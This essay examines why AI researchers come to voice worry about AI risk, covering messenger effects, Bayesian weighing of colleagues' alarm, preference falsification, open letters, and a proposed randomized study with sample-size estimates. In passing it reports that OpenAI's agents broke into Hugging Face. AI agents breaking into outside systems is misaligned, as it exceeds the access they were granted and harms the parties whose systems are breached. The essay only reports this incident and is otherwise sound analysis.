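After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a former colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," and added, "It's just public-facing now." The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes similar messages at other AI companies. If the colleague was right, these people were already worried, and Coxon made it easier for them to admit it.

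Other people can change what a researcher believes about AI risk, or only what she is willing to say about it. In both cases, outsiders see a researcher who used to be silent and now says she is worried.

### Does it matter who makes a claim?

Psychologists test for messenger effects by giving people the same message under different names. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students the same articles on four topics, including whether a nuclear-powered submarine was feasible. Some students believed that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written the submarine article, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across the four topics, the net share of students who moved towards the article's conclusion was 23% when they trusted the source and about 7% when they didn't.

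Few of those students knew anything about submarines, but experts judging work in their own field also respond to names. In 2022 Jürgen Huber and colleagues published an experiment in which more than 500 researchers reviewed a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who has won the Nobel prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, who was little known. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and some neither. Of those who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's.

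A machine learning researcher reading an essay by Hinton is in roughly the same position as these reviewers. But the reviewers were judging the quality of one paper, and a reviewer can give a famous author the benefit of the doubt without changing any belief about the world.

Other experiments have tested the influence of scientists as a group. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, people who read that nearly all scientists agree about climate change raised their average estimate of that agreement from 79% to 92%. People who read that fewer scientists agree lowered theirs from 79% to 67%. The effect on people's own views is smaller. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, with more than 10,000 participants, found only small shifts in belief and worry, and no direct effect on support for public action. The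 messages worked best on people who had not heard them before.

Evidence conflicts on whether people respond to learning that doctors support vaccines. In *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022) told a random part of a Czech sample that 90% of doctors trusted the vaccines. Most people had guessed far fewer. Vaccination was roughly four percentage points higher in the group that was told, and the difference lasted for months. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* describes similar messages that raised people's estimates of medical agreement by about ten points but had no detectable effect on their support for vaccination.

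Nobody could honestly send machine learning researchers a message like these, because their field has no consensus about catastrophe. A truthful message about how widely they disagree would be closer to the one that lowered people's estimates.

Tests on AI risk itself haven't separated the effect of who is speaking from the effect of what they say. The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* heard certain speakers make certain arguments, and either could have raised their estimates. *Paper Summary*, a forum post about American and Dutch adults, covers ten surveys of 50 people each, who estimated the danger before and after seeing one media item, such as a video of Elon Musk, a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warning or an article from Vox. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of participants gave a higher figure afterwards, but the items differed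 in both source and content. Any increase counted, so some of those participants may just have answered a little differently the second time.

A proper test of whether an author's name affects worry would randomly assign machine learning researchers to read the same essay with Hinton's name, a graduate student's name or no name on it, and measure their worry before and after. Nobody seems to have done this. The researchers who rated texts for Gates and Burns said they preferred authors from their own field, but a stated preference doesn't show that the author's name changed how worried they were.

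### When a colleague's alarm is evidence

Scientists constantly take one another's word, so a messenger effect isn't necessarily a failure of reason. The philosopher John Hardwig pointed out in 1985 that a physics paper on the lifetimes of certain particles had 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. Many wouldn't have known how their co-authors had arrived at a given number. They had to trust one another or give up the experiment.

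Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will be dangerously hard to control. A colleague who has spent a year studying the question tells her that he is now worried. She reckons that someone like him would end up worried 60% of the time if the danger were real and 15% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, her new odds are

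1/9 × (0.60 ÷ 0.15) = 4/9

which is a probability of about 31%. She has heard no argument, but if her figures are right, she would be making a mistake if she stayed at 10%.

How much a researcher should learn from a colleague's alarm depends on how likely he would be to feel it if there were no danger. If he worries about everything, and would be worried 60% of the time whether or not the danger was real, she learns nothing from his alarm. A former scoffer's alarm is better evidence, because he would seldom be alarmed if there were no danger. So it can be reasonable to give converts special attention, though their accounts of what converted them may be wrong.

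If a second colleague has reached the same view separately, and she judges him equally reliable, her odds rise to 16/9, a probability of 64%. If he is worried only because the first colleague is, his view adds no evidence and she should stay at 31%. So it matters whether Bengio and Hinton came to their conclusions without talking to each other.

It also matters whether people report the influence of their colleagues. Suppose 30 researchers at one company say that an argument convinced them, when 27 of them were mainly following the other three. An outsider who believes all 30 accounts will count 30 independent judgements when there are only three. She may then become far more worried than the evidence justifies, and if she works in the field, somebody else will count her worry as another independent judgement.

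### Why the colleague drops out of the account

People tend to see others as more conformist than themselves. Pronin, Berger and Molouki (2007), in *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep*, found this in five studies, in matters ranging from consumer purchases to political views. They think this is partly because we judge other people's conformity by what they do, but judge our own by searching our thoughts for a feeling of having conformed, and usually find none. The size of the difference is uncertain because, as Plowman (2025) points out in *Do People Really Think They Are Alone In A Crowd Of Sheep?*, one of the five studies had only 40 participants, all Princeton students.

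People may also forget who told them something before they forget what it was. When Hovland and Weiss questioned their students again four weeks later, those who had read an article from a trusted source no longer agreed with it more than the others did. Two years later, Herbert Kelman and Hovland found in a similar experiment that reminding people of the source brought the difference back. Later psychologists have had trouble reproducing parts of this result. If it holds, a researcher may remember an argument a friend made over lunch but forget how much the friend's reputation made it persuasive. It also suggests that the influence of a single talk by a famous scientist fades, while seeing a worried colleague every day keeps reminding the researcher of the source.

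A researcher who knows that a friend persuaded her still has reasons not to mention the friend. The friend's worry is useful only to people who trust that friend, so a researcher trying to be useful to her audience will pass on the argument, which anyone can examine, much as Bengio referred his readers to Hinton's talk for its explanation. She may also be protecting a colleague who spoke in confidence. And few scientists like admitting that they deferred to someone, even when deferring was sensible.

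So we would expect public accounts to mention arguments much more often than colleagues, whichever had persuaded researchers more. We can't learn from these accounts how much colleagues influenced researchers, and the experiments show only that the influence could be large.

### Saying less than one believes

The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. His main examples, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), include the communist countries of eastern Europe, where many people who detested their governments kept applauding them until 1989. He calls misrepresenting what one believes to be true knowledge falsification. A researcher who thinks AI may be catastrophic but tells her department that the idea is silly is engaging in knowledge falsification, though writers often call both behaviors preference falsification.

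Some researchers have had strong reasons to keep quiet. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that people had been "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist, too extreme". Leahy has an interest in believing that many people secretly agree with him, but there is other evidence of pressure. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). According to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI that year and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

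In a team where everyone else is worried, the same pressure may lead a member who thinks the danger is exaggerated to nod along or sign what the others sign. Public statements can therefore overstate concern in some places and understate it in others.

### Ten researchers who don't change their minds

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how a crowd's behaviour can change suddenly even when its members' wishes don't. He supposed that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In his example, 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 all end up rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the person with a threshold of 0 would riot.

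The same reasoning applies to speaking about AI. Suppose ten researchers at one company, A to J, have each privately thought for two years that there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. The table shows how many colleagues must speak publicly before each researcher will.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | How many speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
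| After A resigns | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| After A resigns, if C is more cautious | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 2 |

At first nobody speaks, because each of them is waiting for at least one other person to do so. Then A resigns and no longer has a job to lose, so her threshold drops to 0 and she publishes a warning. B, who needed one other speaker, speaks next, followed by C, who needed two. By the end of the week all ten have spoken, and a journalist might well report that alarm is spreading through the company, even though each of them still thinks the chance is 20%.

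In the last row, C speaks only after three others have, instead of two. A and B speak, C and D each wait for a third person, and the rest of the company is quiet again. An observer would conclude that the company employs two worried people, when it still has ten.

Suppose the journalist asks J what changed his mind. His mind hasn't changed, but because the question implies that it has, he will probably mention something recent, such as the Hugging Face break-in. In fact, he spoke up because nine of his colleagues already had.

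Coxon's resignation resembles A's in some respects. He told the New York Times that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack had made him more concerned. He described a slow, mainly emotional process in which something "eventually" snapped and he chose to leave. He may have lost his willingness to stay some time after he became worried. After he resigned, Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, among others, made public statements. But employees at these companies had already been speaking publicly, and some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Their beliefs were also changing, as the same article describes concern rising after the July break-in.

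A wave of people disclosing old beliefs may also produce new ones. F, who had assumed that only he and a friend were worried, now learns that five of his colleagues are. If they reached their views separately, he has good reason to raise his 20%, just as the researcher in the earlier example went from 10% to 31%.

### What a signature shows

Three open letters each drew signatures from many researchers. The letters asked for different things, so the signatures are not a straightforward count of those who had come to worry, though people often treat them as one.

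| Letter | What signatories asked for | Signatories | What someone could sign without believing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, from the Future of Life Institute | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 50,000 within two months | That AI may cause a catastrophe, or that a pause would happen |
| May 2023, from the Center for AI Safety | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | More than 350 at first | That extinction is likely |
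| July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* | US support for tools to slow automated AI development, if needed | About 1,200 employees of leading AI companies | That anyone should slow down now, or that extinction is possible |

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study written for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the March 2023 letter to find out why they had signed. Of these, 37 replied, 21 of them in conversation, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Almost none of the respondents expected a pause. They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and all of them thought that AI was moving too fast.

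Three-quarters of the people emailed did not take part, and those who did included a professor of psychiatry and a technology executive, so the proportions may not hold for machine learning researchers. Still, one prominent signatory rejected most of the text, which is enough to show that signing that letter isn't a reliable sign of concern about AI risk, whether long-held or recent.

The May statement is harder to sign without some such concern, because its single sentence is about extinction. The organisers meant it partly to bring out views that people already held. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* notes in its preamble that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that one aim is to create common knowledge of how many experts share these concerns. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and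 so on. In the table of ten researchers, common knowledge of one another's worry was missing. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced concern only in private, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*.

The AI Impacts surveys fit this description, since researchers' median estimate of the risk of extinction was the same before and after the two letters of 2023. Respondents' names weren't published, so social pressure should have affected their answers less than it affected signatures on the letters. But if only a few hundred researchers had become worried, the median would not have moved.

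Hinton signed too, and for him the two kinds of change came close together. Hamilton reports that Hinton had recently changed his view of machine intelligence and had resigned specifically to share his concerns. No one could tell from his signature in May whether he was a recent convert or had been quietly worried for a decade.

The third letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The news could have changed the signatories' minds, or given people who were already worried a good moment to speak. Their published comments support both explanations. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years measuring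 what AI systems can do, wrote that the recent pace of progress "has been a shock". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the organisers for wording the letter so that people could sign without endorsing "a particular view of the risks we face". He also took the signatures as proof that many employees are "terrified" of what may come. But the wording he praised makes the signatures weaker evidence of that fear, because people with different views of the risks could sign.

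### Whose interests does alarm serve?

Critics have a simpler explanation for public alarm, which is that companies profit from it. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. "They're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction," he said, according to OODA Loop, and he called this fear a weapon for lobbyists. The same month, in a post quoted by DailyAI, LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Regulatory capture is when companies get the rules written to suit themselves.

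LeCun made a different accusation against Hinton and Bengio. According to Business Insider, he told Hinton that both men were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research. That claim is about who benefits from their warnings, and its truth doesn't depend on why they came to worry.

By 2026 LeCun's complaint had changed. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) quotes him as saying that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, the movement that has long campaigned about AI risk. He also called Amodei "completely deluded" and said that followers of the movement inside AI companies suffer from "paranoia". LeCun may think Amodei is both sincere and self-serving, but the more deluded Amodei is, the less his warnings can be a lobbying trick, because a deluded person believes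 what he says. LeCun also called the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which is hard to reconcile with the popular theory that companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful.

NBC Chicago reports that Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture, but he would presumably have denied it either way. Hinton had a better answer in his reply to Ng, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2023): "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." He no longer worked for a company that could profit from regulation, so the corporate motive doesn't explain what he said.

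Alexander's reply to the critics relies mostly on dates. Amodei discussed the danger with AI safety advocates in a conversation recorded in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, he was already worried about competing companies neglecting safety. So he can't have invented the worry to help Anthropic. He could still have talked about it more, or in different terms, once it became useful to the company, and the 2013 conversation isn't evidence either way.

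Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside, citing the 2024 AI Impacts survey, in which most respondents were academics. Worry is evidently common among people with no shares in an AI company. But the survey probably reached too few people at the leading companies to show that employees worry no more than academics do.

The critics have the most trouble explaining people who gave up money. Kokotajlo risked his shares, and Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions. These sacrifices are good evidence that both men meant what they said, but not that either was right about AI or about what had persuaded him.

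### The same suspicion, turned on sceptics

LeCun led AI research at Meta in 2023, when the company was giving away its language models and stood to lose from rules against doing so. He now runs his own company, AMI Labs, which Alexander values at $3 billion. Ng leads a fund that builds AI start-ups. A university researcher has less money at stake, but her career, her laboratory and her good opinion of herself may all depend on the work being harmless. Bengio believes that wanting to think well of himself kept him from taking the danger seriously for years.

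People worried about AI risk are quick to explain scepticism psychologically. In a published conversation, Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, and Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety, attribute much of the disagreement to denial and wishful thinking. Ivanov's mother had told him that she wanted to believe he was wrong. But they say at the outset that "doomers" have unhealthy coping mechanisms and delusions too, and that two sceptics could have had the same conversation about doomers. Sceptics may also have more ordinary reasons, such as unfamiliarity with AI safety research, which Field suspects. Unfamiliarity can't explain LeCun's scepticism, because he argued the matter with Russell at length.

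Under Bayes' rule, suspicion can reduce the value of someone's warning to nothing, but it can't turn the warning into evidence of safety unless the person is more likely to warn when there is no danger, and neither Ng nor LeCun has argued that. Suppose the researcher who began at 10% hears a warning from a chief executive who would issue it 80% of the time whether or not the danger was real. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.80 = 1, and she should stay at 10%. If he would issue it 80% of the time when the danger is real and 40% when it isn't, the ratio is 2 and she should go up to about 18%, less than she would for a disinterested colleague. Likewise, if LeCun would deny the danger whatever the facts were, his denial gives nobody a reason to worry more.

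Self-interest may also explain what people say better than it explains what they believe. A motive that appeared in 2023 can explain why someone began to speak that year, but it can't have caused a belief he wrote down ten years earlier.

We should give the most weight to sceptics who gave up jobs in AI safety after concluding that the danger was exaggerated. Few such people have become well known. There may not be many, or they may have less reason than Coxon to announce their views, since people rarely feel a duty to tell the world it is safe. Sceptics inside companies that worry about AI risk may also have thresholds, and might stay quiet until one of them speaks first.

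## How much should a stated reason count, and what evidence would be better?

Bayes' rule can show how much to learn from a colleague's alarm, and also from someone's explanation of why she became alarmed. Suppose Maria, a researcher, says she came to worry because of argument A, that people may be unable to control machines more intelligent than themselves. A counts as a main cause if she would not be worried today without it.

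### Weighing one person's explanation

The numbers in this example are invented. Before Maria explains why she came to worry, we think there is a 20% chance that A was a main cause. We also think that converts name A 70% of the time when it was a main cause and 40% of the time when it wasn't, since A is well known and respectable for a scientist to cite. Out of 100 converts like her, A would be a main cause for 20, and 14 of them would name it. Of the other 80, 32 would name it too. So 46 people would name A, and 14 of them, or about 30%, would be right.

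Then a friend of Maria's finds an email that she sent on the night she read about A. In it she said that she couldn't sleep and wanted to change her research topic. Suppose such emails turn up four times as often among people for whom A was a main cause as among other converts. In odds, the whole calculation is

1/4 × (0.70 ÷ 0.40) × 4 = 7/4

which is a probability of about 64%. The email counts for more than the explanation because Maria might well have named A either way, but would probably not have written that email if A had made little difference to her.

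The result depends heavily on how often converts name A when it wasn't a main cause.

| How often converts name A when it was a main cause, and when it wasn't | Chance that A was a main cause, given Maria's explanation | The same, given the email as well |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 10% | 64% | 88% |
| 70% and 40% | 30% | 64% |
| 70% and 65% | 21% | 52% |
| Maria gives no explanation | 20% | 50% |

In the third row, Maria's explanation raises the chance by only one point, and almost all the rest of the increase comes from the email. Nobody has measured these rates for AI researchers, but the second rate could be high if people tend to give whatever reason seems sensible, as Nisbett and Wilson argued.

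If Maria doesn't mention a possible cause, that may tell us even less. Suppose converts name a colleague 10% of the time when a colleague was a main cause, and 5% of the time when a colleague wasn't. If Maria doesn't mention one, the chance that a colleague was a main cause falls only from 20% to 19%, whereas if she does, it rises to 33%.

Anyone uneasy about choosing exact rates can use ranges, as Befani (2020) recommends in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, an article for people who evaluate public programmes. If converts name A between 30% and 65% of the time when it was not a main cause, the chance that A was a main cause for Maria is 21% to 37% based on her explanation alone, and 52% to 70% with the email as well. Whichever rate in that range is right, the chance is below half on her word alone and above half with the email.

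We can multiply the two ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If Maria reread the email the day before we spoke to her, she would probably have named A whether or not it was a cause, so we should stay near the 50% that the email gives by itself. For the same reason, an interviewer who hears her tell the story five times has only one piece of evidence. Multiplying by 1.75 five times would wrongly raise the chance from 20% to 80%.

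Weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Befani calculates that six independent observations, each 1.5 times as likely if a theory is true as if it is false, raise the theory's probability from 50% to 92%. Accounts from several people who knew Maria at the time, and who haven't compared notes, could therefore be better evidence than a long interview with her.

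Befani also warns that evaluators look harder for evidence that supports theories they like. A persuader who likes argument A should search just as hard for signs that Maria was worried before she came across it. The persuader should also run the same calculation for her colleagues and for ChatGPT.

### What makes an account more credible

A stated reason is stronger evidence if people would seldom give it unless it were true. Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, give the example of someone with a stake in a project. His praise is weak evidence that the project succeeded, because he might have praised it anyway. Many researchers who came to worry about AI risk campaign about it, and they have a similar stake in citing a good argument as their reason.

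| Feature | Why it helps | How it can mislead | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written near the time | The writer has had less time to forget influences or rearrange them | People can miss an influence within minutes, as the stocking shoppers did | Bengio's essay of August 2023, compared with his talks of 2025 |
| Names a dated event | Others can check whether the event came early enough | Famous events come to mind most easily | Hinton's story about PaLM and the joke |
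| Goes against the speaker's interest | The speaker gains nothing by inventing it | Giving up a job shows that a worry is sincere, but not what caused it | Noah Smith's mention of his sick rabbit |
| Stays stable across retellings | If two versions conflict, at least one is wrong | People also repeat a rehearsed mistake | Einstein's changing answers about Michelson and Morley |
| Fits earlier records | The records limit how far the speaker can misremember the old view | They show what someone thought, not why it changed | Carlini's talks from 2018 to 2021 |

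We can account for these features by changing the rates in the calculation. Suppose Maria had explained herself in a post that same month, and that converts who write so soon name A wrongly only 25% of the time. Her explanation would then raise the chance from 20% to 41%, instead of 30%.

Stability deserves the least weight of the five, because Maria draws on earlier tellings each time she repeats her story. A change in the story would count against it more than consistency counts for it. If she admitted that a colleague she admired had persuaded her, that would be fairly strong evidence that her account is accurate, since researchers have reasons to leave that out.

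### When "which one did it?" has no answer

Under the definition of a main cause, Maria's worry can have several. Suppose we follow four groups of 100 researchers, again with invented numbers. Some have heard the argument about control, and some have had a capability shock. The table shows how many in each group become worried.

| | No shock | Shock | Added by the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haven't heard the argument | 2 | 10 | 8 |
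| Have heard the argument | 5 | 40 | 35 |
| Added by the argument | 3 | 30 | |

The argument adds 3 worried people per 100 without a shock and 30 with one. In the group with both, 40 people became worried. Without the argument only 10 would have, so the argument was necessary for 30 of the 40 (75%). Without the shock only 5 would have, so the shock was necessary for 35 (88%). These shares add up to far more than 100%.

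They overlap because most of the 40 needed both causes. If neither the argument nor the shock ever makes anyone less worried, then two people would have become worried anyway, at most three more from the argument alone, and at most eight more from the shock alone. That leaves at least 27 who would not have become worried if either had been missing. If we ask one of them whether it was the argument or the shock, either answer names a real cause but leaves out an equally necessary one.

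Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with diseases. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give a hypothetical example in which people who both smoke and drink get 12 head and neck cancers per 100,000 each year. They would get 3 if they only drank and 4 if they only smoked, so 75% of the cases are due to smoking and 67% to drinking. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, describe a similar case in which 21 of 35 lung cancers needed both asbestos and smoking. They advise researchers to present the separate and joint effects, as the table above does, instead of just adding an interaction term to a statistical model.

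People tend to credit whichever cause came last. Rothman and Greenland compare this to turning on a light. The light needs wiring, power and a working bulb, but we credit the switch because the rest was already in place. Likewise, researchers who had known the argument for AI risk for years would tend to credit ChatGPT for their worry, because it came last.

The cause people pick also depends on whom they compare themselves with. Rothman and Greenland describe a strain of fowl whose shanks turn yellow if the birds eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees only one turn yellow and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain and feeds some birds white corn, concludes that diet causes it. Likewise, in a laboratory where everyone has read Russell's book, the worried people will mostly be those who have seen an impressive model,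 and they will tend to credit the model. At a company where everyone uses the latest model, the worried people will tend to credit the book.

### What to tell researchers now

*The Probability of Causation* (2017) explains that statisticians distinguish the effects of causes, such as whether aspirin would cure a headache, from the causes of effects, such as whether the aspirin someone took is what cured hers. Researchers who explain why they came to worry about AI risk are describing the causes of an effect, but someone trying to persuade others needs to know what effect an argument would have.

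According to *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026), the two can lead to contrasting conclusions, as they do in the invented table. Among researchers who heard the argument but had no shock, five became worried, and the argument made the difference for three of them. If all five describe their own cases correctly, most will credit the argument. But presenting it to 100 similar people would cause only three of them to worry.

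The same argument can also become more effective without any change in its wording. Suppose that in 2019 only 10% of researchers had been shocked by what AI could do. On average the argument would then have added

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.7 worried people per 100

If 80% have been shocked by now, it would add 24.6. Rothman and Greenland make this point about diseases, where a cause has a stronger effect when the other causes it needs are more common. So a persuader shouldn't give up on an argument just because it failed in 2019.

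If the real pattern resembles the invented one, a persuader should first find out what the listener lacks. Someone who expects AI to stall needs to see what current systems can do, and the argument about control will do little for them. Someone who is impressed by the systems but hasn't heard the argument should hear it. The invented table also includes 60 people who have seen what the systems can do and heard the argument, but aren't worried. Repeating either to them is probably a waste of time, and it would be better to ask what they think is wrong with the argument.

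Most people who have had a shock may become worried without hearing the argument, in which case the argument adds little for them and the advice to tell them about it is useless. Bengio and LeCun both had a shock and heard the argument, and only Bengio became worried, but two people can't show how common either response is.

Persuaders probably shouldn't spend much effort on the form of a message. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices of form, such as whether to use a story or a plain argument. The typical difference was small (a correlation of about 0.10), and the form that was more persuasive on average was not reliably more persuasive in a new case. The review covers form more than content, so two quite different arguments about AI might differ more in persuasiveness.

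### A study that could answer the question

Weighing interviews and emails, as in Maria's case, is a form of what evaluators call process tracing. It can explain how a cause produced an effect, but not how large the effect was overall, according to *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the International Institute for Environment and Development. We need an experiment to measure the size of the effect. Field has run the closest thing to one, with four short passages assigned at random, but he notes as a limitation that he did not check whether people's opinions lasted. A fuller version could have four steps.

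1. Invite authors from the main machine learning conferences, and record their views a month before they read anything. They estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from 0 to 100, rate Field's statements, and report when they expect machines to match people and which arguments they have already heard.
2. Assign them at random to three groups. One group reads the argument about control, another reads an argument about misuse, and the comparison group reads an equally long article about AI that doesn't mention catastrophe.
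3. Repeat the ratings straight afterwards. Then ask a counterfactual question, namely what they would have answered today if they had not read the text.
4. Repeat the ratings six months later. Ask what, if anything, has changed their view since the start, and ask them to recall their first answers.

The comparison group matters most at the last step. Over six months, a new model, a break-in or a famous resignation could change everyone's views, so only the difference between the groups would show the effect of the reading.

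*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked people at a Harvard event to choose among seven ranges of probability, and 61% chose the same range before and after. Some ranges were 20 points wide, so many of those people may have changed their estimates without the survey detecting it. A slider from 0 to 100, like the one in *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of whether conversations with AI weaken conspiracy beliefs, would pick up smaller shifts. That study also asked people how far they agreed that "I have heard many arguments against this belief before". A version of that item would separate researchers who are new to an argument from those who have already rejected it.

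The Harvard audience may also have felt pressure to report more worry after the talk, as the survey's write-up acknowledges. The speaker co-wrote that write-up. Anonymous answers help, but the people who collect them should not be known for arguing either side.

The proposed study could also test converts' accounts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after six months 20 of every 100 people who read the argument about control have raised their estimate by at least ten points, compared with 12 of every 100 in the comparison group. If the argument never stopped anyone from becoming more worried, about 8 of the 20 changed because of it, and the other 12 would have changed anyway. If 15 of the 20 say that the reading changed their mind, at least about 7 of them are wrong. The study would begin to measure how often people name an argument that made no difference, which was missing in Maria's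 case.

The study would also test whether readers can tell what they would have thought without the text. If they can, their guesses should match, on average, what the comparison group thinks. The last step would compare the first answers people remember giving with the ones they gave, as Markus did with political opinions.

Even this study couldn't show which 7 people were wrong. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) gives the example of a medicine that raises the share of children in good health from one third to two thirds. Out of every three children who take it, one may have been healthy anyway and the medicine may have helped one more, making it responsible for half of the healthy children. Or it may have helped two and harmed the one who would have been healthy without it, making it responsible for all of them. The trial's results are the same either way, so for any one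 healthy child who took the medicine, the chance that it made the difference could be anything from 50% to 100%.

That is still a better starting point than a guess. If the invented table had come from a real experiment, and Maria had both heard the argument and had a shock, the chance that the argument was a main cause would be at least 75% before she gave her explanation. The experiment would have raised our starting figure from 20% to 75%, and at the original rates, her naming the argument would raise it only from 75% to 84%.

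### How many researchers it would need

The sample size needed depends on how small a shift the study must detect. On Field's five-point scale, answers to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.19. I count a quarter of a point as a modest shift, which is the average change if one reader in four moves one step and the rest don't move. That is about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly equivalent to the correlation of 0.10 that O'Keefe and Hoeken found typical for a change in the form of a message.

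By the usual formula, the number of people needed in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.19² ÷ 0.25² ≈ 355

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. Recording views in advance reduces the number, because researchers can subtract much of the variation that was there before the reading. If the first and last answers have a correlation of 0.7, which is an assumption, the requirement falls to

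355 × (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 180

people per group, or about 545 in three groups. Some will drop out. Field lost 24 of his 111 participants within a single sitting, so it would be prudent to expect to lose 30% over six months and begin with about 780. At Field's response rate of 10%, this means inviting about 7,800 researchers. AI Impacts collected 2,052 responses in 2024 at the same rate, so it must have invited roughly 20,000, and the study is feasible.

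Even after the same adjustment for earlier answers, an experiment as small as Field's can reliably detect only shifts of at least about 0.7 of a point, nearly three times the modest shift. The arguments could therefore work quite well even though he found no effect.

Finding out which of two arguments works better would be harder if both work to some extent and the gap between them is small, because halving the difference to be detected quadruples the sample needed. To detect a gap of an eighth of a point, a study would need about 725 people per group at the end and about 3,100 people at the start, more than the 2,778 who answered the largest of the AI Impacts surveys. Testing whether an argument has a greater effect on researchers whom AI has already surprised would also take a large sample. Detecting a quarter-point difference in effect between them and other researchers would take about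 four times as many people as detecting a quarter-point effect in everyone together.
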